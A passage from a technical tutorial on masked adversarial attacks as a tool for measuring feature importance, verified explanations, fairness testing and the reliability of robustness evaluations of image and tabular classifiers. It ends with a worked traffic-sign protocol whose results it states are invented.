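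Using these numbers to measure importance relies on two assumptions. If S contains the important features, small changes to S should be enough to change the prediction, so Robustness-S should be low. Changes to the other features should have less influence while S stays fixed, so Robustness-S̄ should be high.

Here are both measurements for the four-feature logistic model from earlier, with L2 budgets.

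| S | Only S free | Only the rest free |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.250 | 0.445 |
| Feature 2 | 0.500 | 0.242 |
| Feature 3 | none | 0.223 |
| Feature 4 | none | 0.218 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.224 | none |

Feature 1 scores high on both measures. Changing feature 3 alone can't change the prediction, and freezing it barely increases the perturbation an attack needs, which is 0.218 when all features are free. If features 1 and 2 stay fixed, no valid values of the other two can change the prediction, so features 1 and 2 are sufficient for it.

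The attack can also be targeted. The features that separate a handwritten 7 from a 9 lie at the upper left, where extra ink would close the loop, and those that separate it from a 2 lie at the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would form the base of the 2.

### Scoring a ranking and searching for a better one

Most explanation methods score every feature instead of choosing a set. To evaluate such a ranking, Hsieh and colleagues take the top 5% of features as S, then the top 10%, and so on up to 45%. They plot the smallest successful budget against the size of S and compute the area under the curve (AUC) by adding up trapezoids:

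AUC = the sum of (yᵢ + yᵢ₋₁)/2 × (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is a set size and yᵢ the budget at that size. A good ranking has a small area when the top features are free and a large area when the rest are free. They estimated each budget with binary search and 100 steps of PGD under L2, and averaged over 100 inputs.

They also searched for the best S directly. The simple greedy method starts with an empty set, tries each remaining feature and adds the one that helps most. Like the gradient rankings used in sparse attacks, it overlooks features that matter only together. For example, if the smallest budget is 0.4 when features 3 and 4 are both free and 1.0 otherwise, adding either feature alone doesn't lower the budget, so the greedy method has no reason to choose it.

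Greedy-AS fixes this by separately adding each of 5,000 random subsets of the remaining features to S and measuring the budget. It fits a linear regression to predict the budget from the features each subset contains. In the example, freeing feature 3 lowers the budget by 0.6 only in the half of the subsets that contain feature 4, so its coefficient is −0.3. This average contribution is the Banzhaf value from the study of voting power. The method then adds the best 5% of features to S and repeats.

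The table compares rankings for an MNIST network with 99% accuracy and an ImageNet ResNet. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features, and leave-one-out replaces one feature at a time.

| Ranking | MNIST, top features free (lower is better) | MNIST, rest free (higher is better) | ImageNet, top features free (lower is better) | ImageNet, rest free (higher is better) |
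|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| Size of the gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 91.97 | 85.98 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 104.38 | 74.14 | 58.46 | 22.29 |
| Simple greedy | 171.56 | 83.57 | 58.45 | 21.16 |
| Random | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

The set sizes are probably in percent. If so, the curves are 40 units wide, and an area of 82.81 means an average budget of about 2.1.

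Greedy-AS optimises the quantity reported in the table, so its lead is unsurprising, as Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge. The plain gradient does strikingly well. Its gap to Greedy-AS on ImageNet with the top features free wasn't statistically significant, and it takes 0.024 seconds per image, compared with 136 seconds for Greedy-AS. On the same ImageNet measure, a random ranking even beat SHAP and leave-one-out.

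The third dataset was Yahoo! Answers, where a recurrent network sorts text into ten topics. Each word is represented by several numbers, which were masked together so that the attack freed or froze whole words. Greedy-AS again had the best scores, 2.41 with the top words free and 2.13 with the rest free, compared with 2.91 and 1.97 for the gradient. In a separate study, 30 people marked the words they thought relevant, and Greedy-AS matched their choices slightly better than the other rankings. This is evidence that people find its explanations plausible, but the network may not use the words that people would.

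The chosen features can also be unstable. On MNIST, changing the image by at most 0.1 could replace 61% of the pixels that Greedy-AS ranked in the top fifth, compared with 45% for the gradient and 85% for a random ranking. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the model's decision boundary may be responsible. Whether or not it is, the instability makes an explanation of a single image hard to rely on.

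### Small changes and deleted features

The more common test deletes features. A network needs a value for every input, so the tester deletes a pixel by replacing it with a baseline value such as black. The Deletion score is the model's output for its predicted label after the tester replaces the top-ranked features, and the Insertion score is the output after the tester replaces all the others. A good ranking has a low Deletion score and a high Insertion score.

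The choice of baseline can decide the result. If the baseline is black, replacing the pixels of a black dog changes nothing, so the dog seems not to matter even if the model relies on it. Features far from the baseline tend to score higher because replacing them changes the input more. Integrated gradients have the same bias, since they multiply each feature's average gradient by its difference from the baseline.

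On MNIST, SHAP computed with a black baseline had the best Deletion score of nine rankings when the test also used black, with an area of 66.36. When the test used white, the area rose to 647.68, worse than a random ranking. Greedy-AS's area changed much less, from 252.44 with black to 223.99 with white. But it ranked sixth of nine with black, so avoiding a baseline, as Greedy-AS does, doesn't make a ranking the best under every test.

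Robustness-S needs no baseline, but it has a different weakness. Consider a model with three features between 0 and 1 and the score

4σ(20(a − 0.5)) + 0.5b − 8c − 2

where σ is the sigmoid and a positive score means class 1. The input is a = 1, b = 0.4 and c = 0, and its score is 2.20. As long as c stays at 0, feature a decides the class almost alone: any b gives class 1 when a = 1 and class 0 when a = 0. But the sigmoid is saturated at a = 1, meaning that it is nearly flat there.

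| Feature | Gradient of the score | Largest fall in score within 0.1 | Smallest successful budget | Score with the feature set to 0 | Score with the feature set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.51 | −1.80 | 2.20 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.05 | none | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| c | −8 | 0.8 | 0.275 | 2.20 | −5.80 |

Deletion identifies a but misses c with a baseline of 0, and does the reverse with a baseline of 1. Ranking features by the smallest budget that changes the prediction identifies both, but puts c first because a has to cross the flat stretch before the score changes. A masked attack with a fixed budget of 0.1 changes no predictions here, and ranking the features by how far it lowers the score would put a last, behind a feature that can't change the class.

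Deletion measures the effect of one large change that the tester picks, while Robustness-S measures the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. Deletion with a baseline of 0 is the better test of whether the prediction would change if a sensor failed and read 0. The masked attack is better for testing small errors in the sensor's reading.

The attack may also fail to find the smallest budget. If we replace 20 with 40 in the formula, the smallest budget for a is still just over 0.5, but single-precision arithmetic now rounds the slope at a = 1 to zero. PGD started from the original input therefore never changes a, however large the budget. A tester would conclude that a can't change the prediction, even though setting a to 0 changes it.

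### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

A successful attack on S proves that changing those features can change the prediction, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it can't. All of Hsieh and colleagues' budgets are therefore upper bounds on the smallest change that works, and they can rank two feature sets in the wrong order. For example, the true budgets might be 0.30 and 0.40 while PGD finds 0.50 and 0.45.

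A verifier computes a range that contains the model's outputs for every perturbation of S within ε. If the predicted label scores highest throughout that range, no such perturbation can change the prediction, so ε is a lower bound on Robustness-S. Combining this with an attack's upper bound can show which of two sets is less robust. If an attack succeeds on S at 0.30 and a verifier proves that no change to T within 0.35 works, then S is less robust than T, and no better attack could reverse this.

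The simplest verifier is interval bound propagation. It represents each free element as an interval and each frozen element as a single number, then computes lower and upper bounds on every unit, layer by layer. This is fast, but the bounds can be very loose. Suppose a free element with value 0.5 feeds two identical units, and the predicted label's lead is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1, so the lead is always 0.1. With ε = 0.2, each unit ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so the computed minimum is 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.3 and the proof fails. Tighter methods carry linear formulas through the network so that the two units cancel, but they take more computation. Finding the exact smallest budget is NP-hard for neural networks in general.

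*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) uses such bounds to rank image regions. Its method, EVA, starts from the adversarial overlap, which is the largest lead that any perturbation can give another label over the predicted one. EVA bounds this from above by subtracting the lowest possible score of the predicted label from the highest possible score of any other label. It computes the bound once with every pixel free to change and again with one region frozen, and the drop is that region's importance. If the bound is 5 with every pixel free and 3 with a dog's head frozen, the head's importance is 2.

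Fel and colleagues divided each image into a 12-by-12 grid and compared EVA with other methods. Lower Robustness-S is better here because the top-ranked regions are the ones allowed to change. The times are for 500 explanations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet.

| Method | MNIST | Time | CIFAR-10 | Time | ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.071 | 0.04 s | 0.026 | 0.16 s | 0.769 | 0.36 s |
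| Greedy-AS | 0.061 | 335 s | 0.013 | 4,618 s | 0.612 | 18,005 s |
| EVA | 0.069 | 1.29 s | 0.025 | 12.7 s | 0.758 | 6,454 s |

EVA is far faster than Greedy-AS, which can take more than 50,000 attacks for one explanation, but it hardly improves on the gradient in Robustness-S. Fel and colleagues point out that PGD both computes the Robustness-S scores and guides Greedy-AS, which favours Greedy-AS in this comparison. EVA's advantage is clearer on Deletion, where it scored 0.089 on MNIST, compared with 0.185 for the next best method.

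EVA guarantees that its bounds cover every allowed perturbation, but not that it ranks regions correctly. Suppose the true overlap falls from 3 to 1 when region A is frozen and from 3 to 2 when region B is frozen, so A matters more. If the upper bounds are 5 with nothing frozen, 4 with A frozen and 2.5 with B frozen, EVA gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2.5, which wrongly ranks B first. This can happen because the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true drop. Tighter bounds reduce the risk of a wrong ranking, and they also gave better explanations. On MNIST, moving from interval propagation to a combination of three methods cut the average bound from 4.58 to 1.55 and improved the Deletion score from 0.148 to 0.089.

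Network size is the main obstacle. The tightest combination of bounds was practical only for the MNIST network, which had only fully connected layers. For VGG-16, the ImageNet network, Fel and colleagues sampled perturbations to estimate the range of the 4,096 units in the second-to-last layer and computed bounds only from that layer onward. Sampling can miss the extremes, so the ImageNet results are not guaranteed.

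### Explanations with a proof

A verifier can also prove that a set of features is sufficient, which EVA's scores don't do. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a set of features S as a minimal sufficient explanation within a radius ε if, with S fixed, no change to the other features within ε alters the prediction, and removing any single feature from S breaks this guarantee. In the terms used above, Robustness-S̄ is provably larger than ε.

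*VeriX* (2022) finds such a set by going through the features once. It starts with every feature frozen and frees them one at a time, each time calling a verifier to check whether the prediction holds for every allowed change to all the free features together. If it does, the feature stays free; otherwise, *VeriX* freezes it again and adds it to the explanation.

On the logistic model, with an L∞ budget of 0.2, the logit starts at 0.5. In the order 4, 3, 2, 1, freeing features 4, 3 and 2 lowers the minimum logit to 0.48, then 0.38, then 0.18. Freeing feature 1 as well would lower it to −0.22, so the explanation is feature 1. In the order 1, 4, 3, 2, freeing features 1 and 4 lowers the minimum logit to 0.10 and then 0.08. Freeing feature 3 as well would lower it to −0.02, and freeing feature 2 instead would lower it to −0.12, so the explanation is features 2 and 3.

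Both explanations are correct and minimal, but they have no feature in common, and the second leaves out the feature with the largest weight. A proof that S is sufficient therefore doesn't show that the other features are unimportant. Changing feature 1 by up to 0.2 can't change the prediction while features 2 and 3 stay fixed, but feature 1 accounts for most of the change in the model's output when all four features change.

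The result also depends on the verifier. If the verifier is sound, meaning it never approves a false claim, the explanation is sufficient. The explanation is guaranteed to be minimal only if the verifier is also complete, meaning it proves every true claim. An incomplete verifier can leave unnecessary features in the explanation. The method needs one check per feature, and each check can be slow. A CIFAR-10 image would need 3,072 checks if each element were a separate feature.

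Later work mostly tries to reduce the computing time. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) presents FaVeX, which is up to ten times faster than earlier algorithms on small fully connected networks. Verifiers are incomplete in practice even on medium-sized networks, so for larger convolutional networks the paper relaxes the definition to allow for features whose effect the verifier can't determine. *FAME* (2026) doesn't use a feature order and claims to be the first formal method to work without one. It describes VeriX+ as the best earlier compromise between explanation size and computing time.

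### A subset attack as a fairness test

Fairness research also uses masked attacks. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studies models that several organisations train together, each holding different columns of data about the same people. For example, a bank might hold account histories while an employer holds income records. The paper's method, SCC-VFL, aims to keep the prediction about a person stable under a hypothetical change in a protected characteristic such as age.

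SCC-VFL divides the columns into non-descendants, which it assumes age doesn't affect, and mediators, through which age may affect the decision. Some mediators count as proxies, which the model shouldn't use to pass on information about age. During training, a generator edits mediators to suit a different age group, and a penalty discourages these edits from changing the model's prediction.

One of the tests runs PGD with an element mask that lets it change only the mediators. Wasif and colleagues ran this test on German Credit, a dataset of about 1,000 loan applicants, with age split at 25. Their example mask lets PGD change loan purpose, employment and housing, but not the loan amount or the number of dependents. PGD took 20 steps of size ε/5, and an attack succeeded if it changed the predicted class. The table gives success rates averaged over 30 training runs.

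| Training method | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes age information without masks | 2.24% | 5.97% | 11.41% | 21.67% |
| Edits all columns | 1.94% | 5.14% | 10.36% | 20.64% |
| Edits mediators, ignores proxies | 2.09% | 5.36% | 10.37% | 20.11% |
| Consistency penalty, no generator | 1.28% | 3.50% | 7.54% | 15.02% |
| SCC-VFL | 1.03% | 2.44% | 4.53% | 9.30% |

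PGD is a useful check because SCC-VFL trains the model against its own generator. The generator's edits changed only 0.09% of predictions on German Credit. PGD changed about ten times as many at its smallest budget and about a hundred times as many at its largest, so the model is less stable to changes in these columns than it appears under the generator's edits. Some of the altered rows may not describe possible applicants, since PGD can shift a category such as loan purpose by a fraction.

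A low success rate still doesn't establish causal fairness, which concerns how the decision would differ if the person's age were different. Age isn't one of the model's inputs, so no mask can let the attack change it. PGD changes the mediators in whatever direction raises the loss, but being younger might change them in a different direction or by much more than PGD does.

Suppose an applicant's logit is 0.5 and length of employment, measured in standard deviations, has a weight of 0.4. An attack on that column with ε = 0.2 lowers the logit by 0.08 and fails. But if being younger would have shortened the applicant's employment by 1.5 standard deviations, the logit would fall by 0.6 and the decision would change. The model passes the masked test even though age affects the decision through employment. Conversely, if the mask mistakenly includes a column that is unrelated to age and has a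 weight of 3, the attack succeeds by changing that column.

Such mistakes are possible because SCC-VFL's masks rest on statistical association. Wasif and colleagues say that this screening doesn't identify causes and that people have to decide which mediators are acceptable. They also warn that a model can be consistently discriminatory if that decision is unjust. Testing the causal claim would require a causal model of how the other columns depend on age, and the result would be only as reliable as that model.

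As with the credit models in the previous section, a model that gave everyone the same answer would look perfectly robust. On German Credit, where about 70% of applicants are good risks, approving everyone would be about 70% accurate. SCC-VFL was 72.2% accurate, and the other methods were between 71.8% and 73.5% accurate. Models with similar accuracies can approve different numbers of people, so the attack results should be read alongside the approval rates.

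It isn't clear which part of SCC-VFL makes the attack less successful, either. Wasif and colleagues partly credit the consistency penalty, which they say flattens the model's decision boundary along the mediators. In one experiment, the generator could change 0.11% of predictions with the penalty and 0.63% without it. But in another, it changed none when the penalty's weight was set to zero. Wasif and colleagues didn't rerun PGD in either experiment, though doing so would have tested their explanation directly.

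## When a masked test can be trusted

A masked test can make a model look robust to changes in certain inputs when it isn't. This can happen if the comparison between masks is unfair, for instance because one mask lets the attack change far more elements than another, or if the attack is too weak to find errors that exist.

### How mask size changes the budget

Suppose a model is linear, the correct label leads the next best by M, and every entry in the gradient of that lead has the same absolute value, a. Under an L∞ budget ε, an attack can move all k free elements by ε, which lowers the lead by εka. It needs a budget of M/(ka) to bring the lead to zero. Under L2, the best attack moves each free element by ε/√k and lowers the lead by εa√k, so it needs M/(a√k). Putting d in place of k gives the budgets for an attack on the whole input. Freezing all but k elements therefore multiplies the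 smallest successful budget by

- d/k under L∞;
- √(d/k) under L2.

A 16-by-16 square of a CIFAR-10 image has 768 of the 3,072 elements, so the factors are 4 and 2. They depend only on the square's size, not on what it shows. If a model withstands L∞ changes four times as large when the attack can change only that quarter of the image, the tester has learned nothing specific to that quarter.

Real networks aren't linear and their gradients aren't equal across elements, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) found the L2 rule accurate for random subspaces. A random subspace of dimension m contains every combination of m randomly drawn directions, each of which changes all the elements. On a small CIFAR-10 network, perturbations from subspaces with a quarter of the dimensions had to be 2.02 times as long as unrestricted ones, on average, and the rule predicts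 2. With a hundredth of the dimensions, the average was 11 and the rule predicts 10.

In a linear model with no range limits, an element mask multiplies the smallest L2 change that flips the prediction by exactly the length of the full gradient divided by the length of the masked gradient. A large random subspace nearly always captures about m/d of the gradient's squared length because its directions spread over all the elements, but the share captured by a hand-picked mask depends on which elements it leaves free. If the mask frees a quarter of the elements and they account for 64% of the squared length, the factor is 1/√0.64 = 1.25, and if they account for 4%, it is 5. The result of Fawzi and colleagues also requires a fairly flat decision boundary, and a flatter one as m/d shrinks, so the √(d/m) rule is least dependable for small masks.

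Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, studied how vulnerability changes when the network itself has more inputs. Standard initialisation gives a unit smaller weights when it has more inputs, so each gradient entry shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of network inputs. The sum of the entries' absolute values, which determines the effect of an L∞ attack, then grows as √d instead of d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels a side, trained a new network for each size, and found the same growth after training, although strong adversarial training removed it.

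This rule doesn't apply to masks, because masking a trained network doesn't change its weights. Going from 3,072 inputs to 768 doubles the smallest L∞ budget if the tester trains a new network for the smaller input, but quadruples it if the tester masks a fixed network with equal gradients.

The difference matters for the background-removal experiment of Vaishnavi and colleagues, where the √d rule gives a factor of about 2 on traffic signs. They trained new networks, but the blacked-out pixels were still inputs, so the initial weights were no larger than before. The factor from attacking fewer pixels could therefore be nearer 4. Attacking the whole-image model through the same foreground pixels would have helped separate the effect of attacking fewer pixels from that of blacking out the background.

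### Random masks of the same size

The best control for mask size is a set of random masks with the same number of free elements. Results from these masks reflect the model's real gradients, curvature and range limits, which the formulas leave out. The random masks should also have the same shape as the mask being tested, since a convolutional network may respond differently to 256 scattered pixels than to one 16-by-16 square. For a square mask, the control is the same square at random positions. For tabular data, it is a random choice of columns, with the columns of each one-hot category kept together.

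Suppose an attack needs an L∞ budget of at least 0.010 to succeed when it can change every element, and at least 0.025 when it can change only the quarter of the picture that contains a face. If random quarters need between 0.035 and 0.050, the model is unusually sensitive to changes in the face, even though the face looks robust compared with the whole picture. With 19 random masks, a 20th random mask would still have the lowest budget by chance about one time in 20.

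This calculation assumes that the tester chose the face mask before seeing any results. Someone who tries 20 regions and reports the most sensitive one has run a small worst-mask search and should say so.

### Units and joint masks

The choice of units can determine which feature looks more vulnerable. Suppose an applicant's lead is 0.5, and the model's weights are 0.00002 per euro of income and 0.05 per year of employment. Changing the prediction then takes a change of 25,000 euros in income or 10 years in employment. If the standard deviations are 20,000 euros and 4 years, income has to change by 1.25 standard deviations and employment by 2.5, so income looks more vulnerable. If clerks typically misrecord income by 500 euros and employment by a year, the same changes are 50 typical errors for income and 10 for employment, so employment looks more vulnerable.

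Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. Standard deviations suit a general comparison of features, although a few very high incomes can inflate them. Typical errors suit a test of data quality. A test for dishonest applicants needs a scale based on the largest change that would escape notice. The tester has to choose the scale before running the attack and report it, because the choice can change the ranking.

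Testing features one at a time can also miss attacks that succeed only by changing several features together, even in a linear model. If the correct class's lead is 0.5 and an attack can lower it by 0.3 through camera A and by 0.3 through camera B, neither change is enough alone, but together they lower the lead to −0.1.

Interactions can hide a weakness completely. Suppose the lead is

0.5 − 2δ₁δ₂

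with an L∞ budget of 0.6. Changing either element alone does nothing, so both look irrelevant. Raising both by 0.6 lowers the lead by 0.72 and changes the prediction. Both gradients are zero at the original input, so even an attack with both elements free finds nothing unless it has a random start.

A tester should therefore run masks jointly as well as separately. The interaction at that budget is the joint fall in the lead minus the sum of the separate falls. It is 0 for the cameras and 0.72 here. Ten groups of features have only 45 pairs but 1,023 non-empty combinations. If there are too many combinations to run, the tester can try all the pairs, all the groups at once, and any combination that a real attacker could plausibly reach.

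### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

Gradient masking was widespread among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. The paper's own attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. It distinguishes three causes, each with its own remedy:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the model rounds its input. The attacker runs the troublesome layer normally but replaces its derivative with that of a smooth approximation.
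- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the model adds randomness. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the input through many rounds of computation. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of variables that avoid those rounds.

Ordinary mistakes in running an attack can be just as misleading. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the original evaluations of several published defences on 100 images each, then repaired the attacks. All the attacks could change every input element.

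| Main problem | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, repaired attack | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated outputs | 95% | 1% | Compute the loss from the logits |
| Noisy gradients | 67% | 9% | Average over nearby points and take more steps |
| Random changes to the input | 32% | 0% | Average over nearby points and take more steps |
| Too few steps | 48% | 0% | Take 100 steps instead of 10 |
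| Steps too small | 77% | 1% | Normalise the gradient and take 100 steps instead of 50 |

Pintor and colleagues also found that, like Captum's PGD, the versions in four other popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned their last point instead of their best. For the defence with noisy gradients, this discarded a successful example on 23% of the images.

Even a better attack can badly overestimate a model's robustness if it is run with only one loss, because the more effective loss can differ between models. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the saturated model with 99% robust accuracy, while the DLR loss reduced it to 0%. On the defence in the last row, cross-entropy left 3% and the DLR loss left 68%.

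### Checking the attack

When a masked attack fails, the tester can first check whether the free elements affect the model's output by making large random changes to them. If the output hardly changes, the model may ignore those inputs in this context. If it changes a lot while the gradient is near zero, the gradient is why the attack failed. The tester can also check the gradient for one free element by raising and lowering that element by 0.001 and dividing the difference in loss by 0.002. The result should roughly match the gradient.

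A masked test also needs enough attack steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends plotting attack success against the number of steps and confirming that doubling the steps doesn't find more errors. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss so far and flag an attack if its last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement. A flat curve shows only that the attack has stopped improving, possibly at a poor local maximum.

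Durgule (2026) argues in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that loss curves are easy to overinterpret. The evidence comes from two networks trained on PGD examples from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, one with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and the other with a budget of 0.2. During 20 steps of PGD, their average losses followed similar curves and ended only 0.052 apart. Yet under attack at 0.2, the first network was 8.35% accurate and the second 68.24%.

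The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1. The networks were 72.98% and 75.26% accurate at that budget, so similar curves are about what one would expect. Durgule's gradient measurements are better evidence. After the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the first network and 0.198 for the second, although the two were about equally robust at that budget. Durgule also argues that the step at which each image first fails clearly separates the two networks. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracies at 0.1, which imply that about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images remain so through all 20 steps. The study covers one small architecture and uses no gradient-free attack. For a masked test, the practical advice is to record the curve at the same budget and with the same mask as the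 reported score.

Restarts show whether the result depends on where the attack begins. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten random starting points. If the attack still finds many new errors on the tenth start, more starts will probably find more.

A standard check on an unmasked attack is to run it with a very large budget, which should reduce robust accuracy to zero, as with the ballot classifier. An L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same plain grey, so the classifier can only guess. Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited attacks on ten images for each of six recent defences. The attacks failed on two to five images for five of the defences and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues therefore call the evaluations unreliable, though an attack that gets stuck at an unlimited budget may still work well at 8/255.

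A masked attack can work correctly and still fall short of 100% success, even with no budget limit, because the frozen elements may hold enough information for the right answer. In the four-feature logistic model, for example, no valid value of feature 4 changes the prediction. To test the attack code and the model's gradients, the tester can run the large-budget check with every element free. The tester can then check the masked attack by replacing the free region with the same region from images of other classes. If a replacement changes the prediction but the masked attack with no budget limit doesn't, the attack has missed a known error.

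Masks of different sizes provide another check. If the attack succeeds on an image with a small mask but fails at the same budget with a larger mask that contains the small one, the second attack is too weak. Starting the second attack from the first attack's perturbation corrects the result for that image, but the tester should also find out why the second attack failed at first.

Gradient-free attacks should rarely succeed where PGD fails. If they often do, gradient masking is likely. These attacks and random search must use the same element mask and budget as PGD. For random search, Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. Random search is more informative when the mask is small. In a linear model, a random L2 perturbation of k elements typically has to be about √k times as long as the best one to have the same effect, which is 28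 times for 768 elements but only twice for four. If the mask leaves only one column free, the tester can try a thousand values across the allowed range, and if they all fail, a successful attack in that range is very unlikely.

In a transfer attack, the tester runs masked PGD on another model and gives the resulting inputs to the model under test, so the attack doesn't use the tested model's gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as similar as possible to the tested model, such as the same network without its defence. A transfer attack usually finds fewer errors than a direct attack, so if it finds more, the direct attack may be unreliable.

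Finally, the attack should succeed on a model with a known answer, such as the four-feature model, whose smallest budget for each mask is known exactly. An attack that can't reproduce these budgets has a bug or poor settings. Carlini and colleagues stress that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. A model can pass every check here and still fail against an untried attack, and only a verifier can rule that out.

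### A protocol with a worked example

Suppose a tester wants to know whether someone could fool a traffic-sign classifier by sticking a clear, faintly printed film over the top-left quarter of a sign. The images are 32 by 32 pixels in colour, and the results below are invented.

1. Before running anything, the tester writes down the threat. The attacker knows the model, can change only the top-left quarter, and wants any wrong label. The film can shift each colour value by at most 16/255.
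2. The mask therefore frees a 16-by-16 square, or 768 of 3,072 elements, with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and a valid range from 0 to 1.
3. The tester draws 1,000 test images at random and measures clean accuracy on them. Images that the model already misclassifies stay in the test and count as errors.
4. The code assertions described earlier confirm that the frozen elements don't change. The attack also reproduces the exact budgets of the four-feature model.
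5. Masked PGD runs with steps of 4/255, first for 40 steps from one start, then from ten starts, then for 80 steps. The tester adds a masked gradient-free attack and a transfer attack from a second network.
6. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all the attacks.

| Attack | Correct images, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 960 |
| FGSM | 811 |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 745 |
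| PGD, 40 steps, ten starts | 722 |
| PGD, 80 steps, ten starts | 720 |
| Square Attack, masked | 768 |
| Transfer from a second network | 879 |
| All attacks combined | 716 |

PGD with ten starts finds 23 more errors than with one, so a single start wasn't enough. Doubling the steps adds only two more. The other attacks find four errors that PGD missed, which is too few to suggest gradient masking, though the tester should look at those four images. If the other attacks had found 60, the tester would need to repair PGD next. When every element is free to change and there is no budget limit, PGD makes the model misclassify every image, as it should.

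The tester then repeats the attacks on the same images with 19 squares of the same size at random positions. Robust accuracy ranges from 48.3% to 69.0%, with a median of 60.2%. The top-left square, at 71.6%, is less vulnerable than any of them, probably because squares nearer the middle cover more of the sign's symbol. Comparing the top-left square only with an attack on the whole image would have mixed the effect of position with the effect of size.

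Because the 1,000 images are a sample, the robust accuracy has a standard error of √(0.716 × 0.284/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 68.8% to 74.4%. Smaller samples give much wider intervals. The 9% in the table from Pintor and colleagues comes from 100 images and has an interval of about 5% to 16%. Even if an attack fails on all 100 images in a test, up to about 3% of all images could still be vulnerable to it. These intervals don't account for the chance that the attacks missed some adversarial examples, which can only make the true robust accuracy lower.

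A report of the result might read:

> The classifier's robust accuracy is at most 71.6% on 1,000 random test images (95% sampling interval 68.8% to 74.4%) when attacks can change only the top-left 16-by-16 pixels (768 of 3,072 elements) within an L∞ budget of 16/255. Its clean accuracy is 96.0%. We ran masked PGD for 40 and 80 steps of 4/255 from ten random starts, along with FGSM, masked Square Attack and transfer from a second network, and counted the worst result for each image. For 19 random squares of the same size, robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 69.0%.

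The tester should publish the mask as a file along with the code, the model and the list of images, because a description such as "the top-left quarter" can be implemented with an off-by-one error or a flipped axis. Anyone who later finds a stronger attack can then run it on exactly the same problem. A comparison of two masks should use the number of images that fail only under the first and the number that fail only under the second. If these counts are 40 and 25, the difference of 15 is about 1.9 times its standard error of √65, which is suggestive but just below the usual threshold of 1.96.
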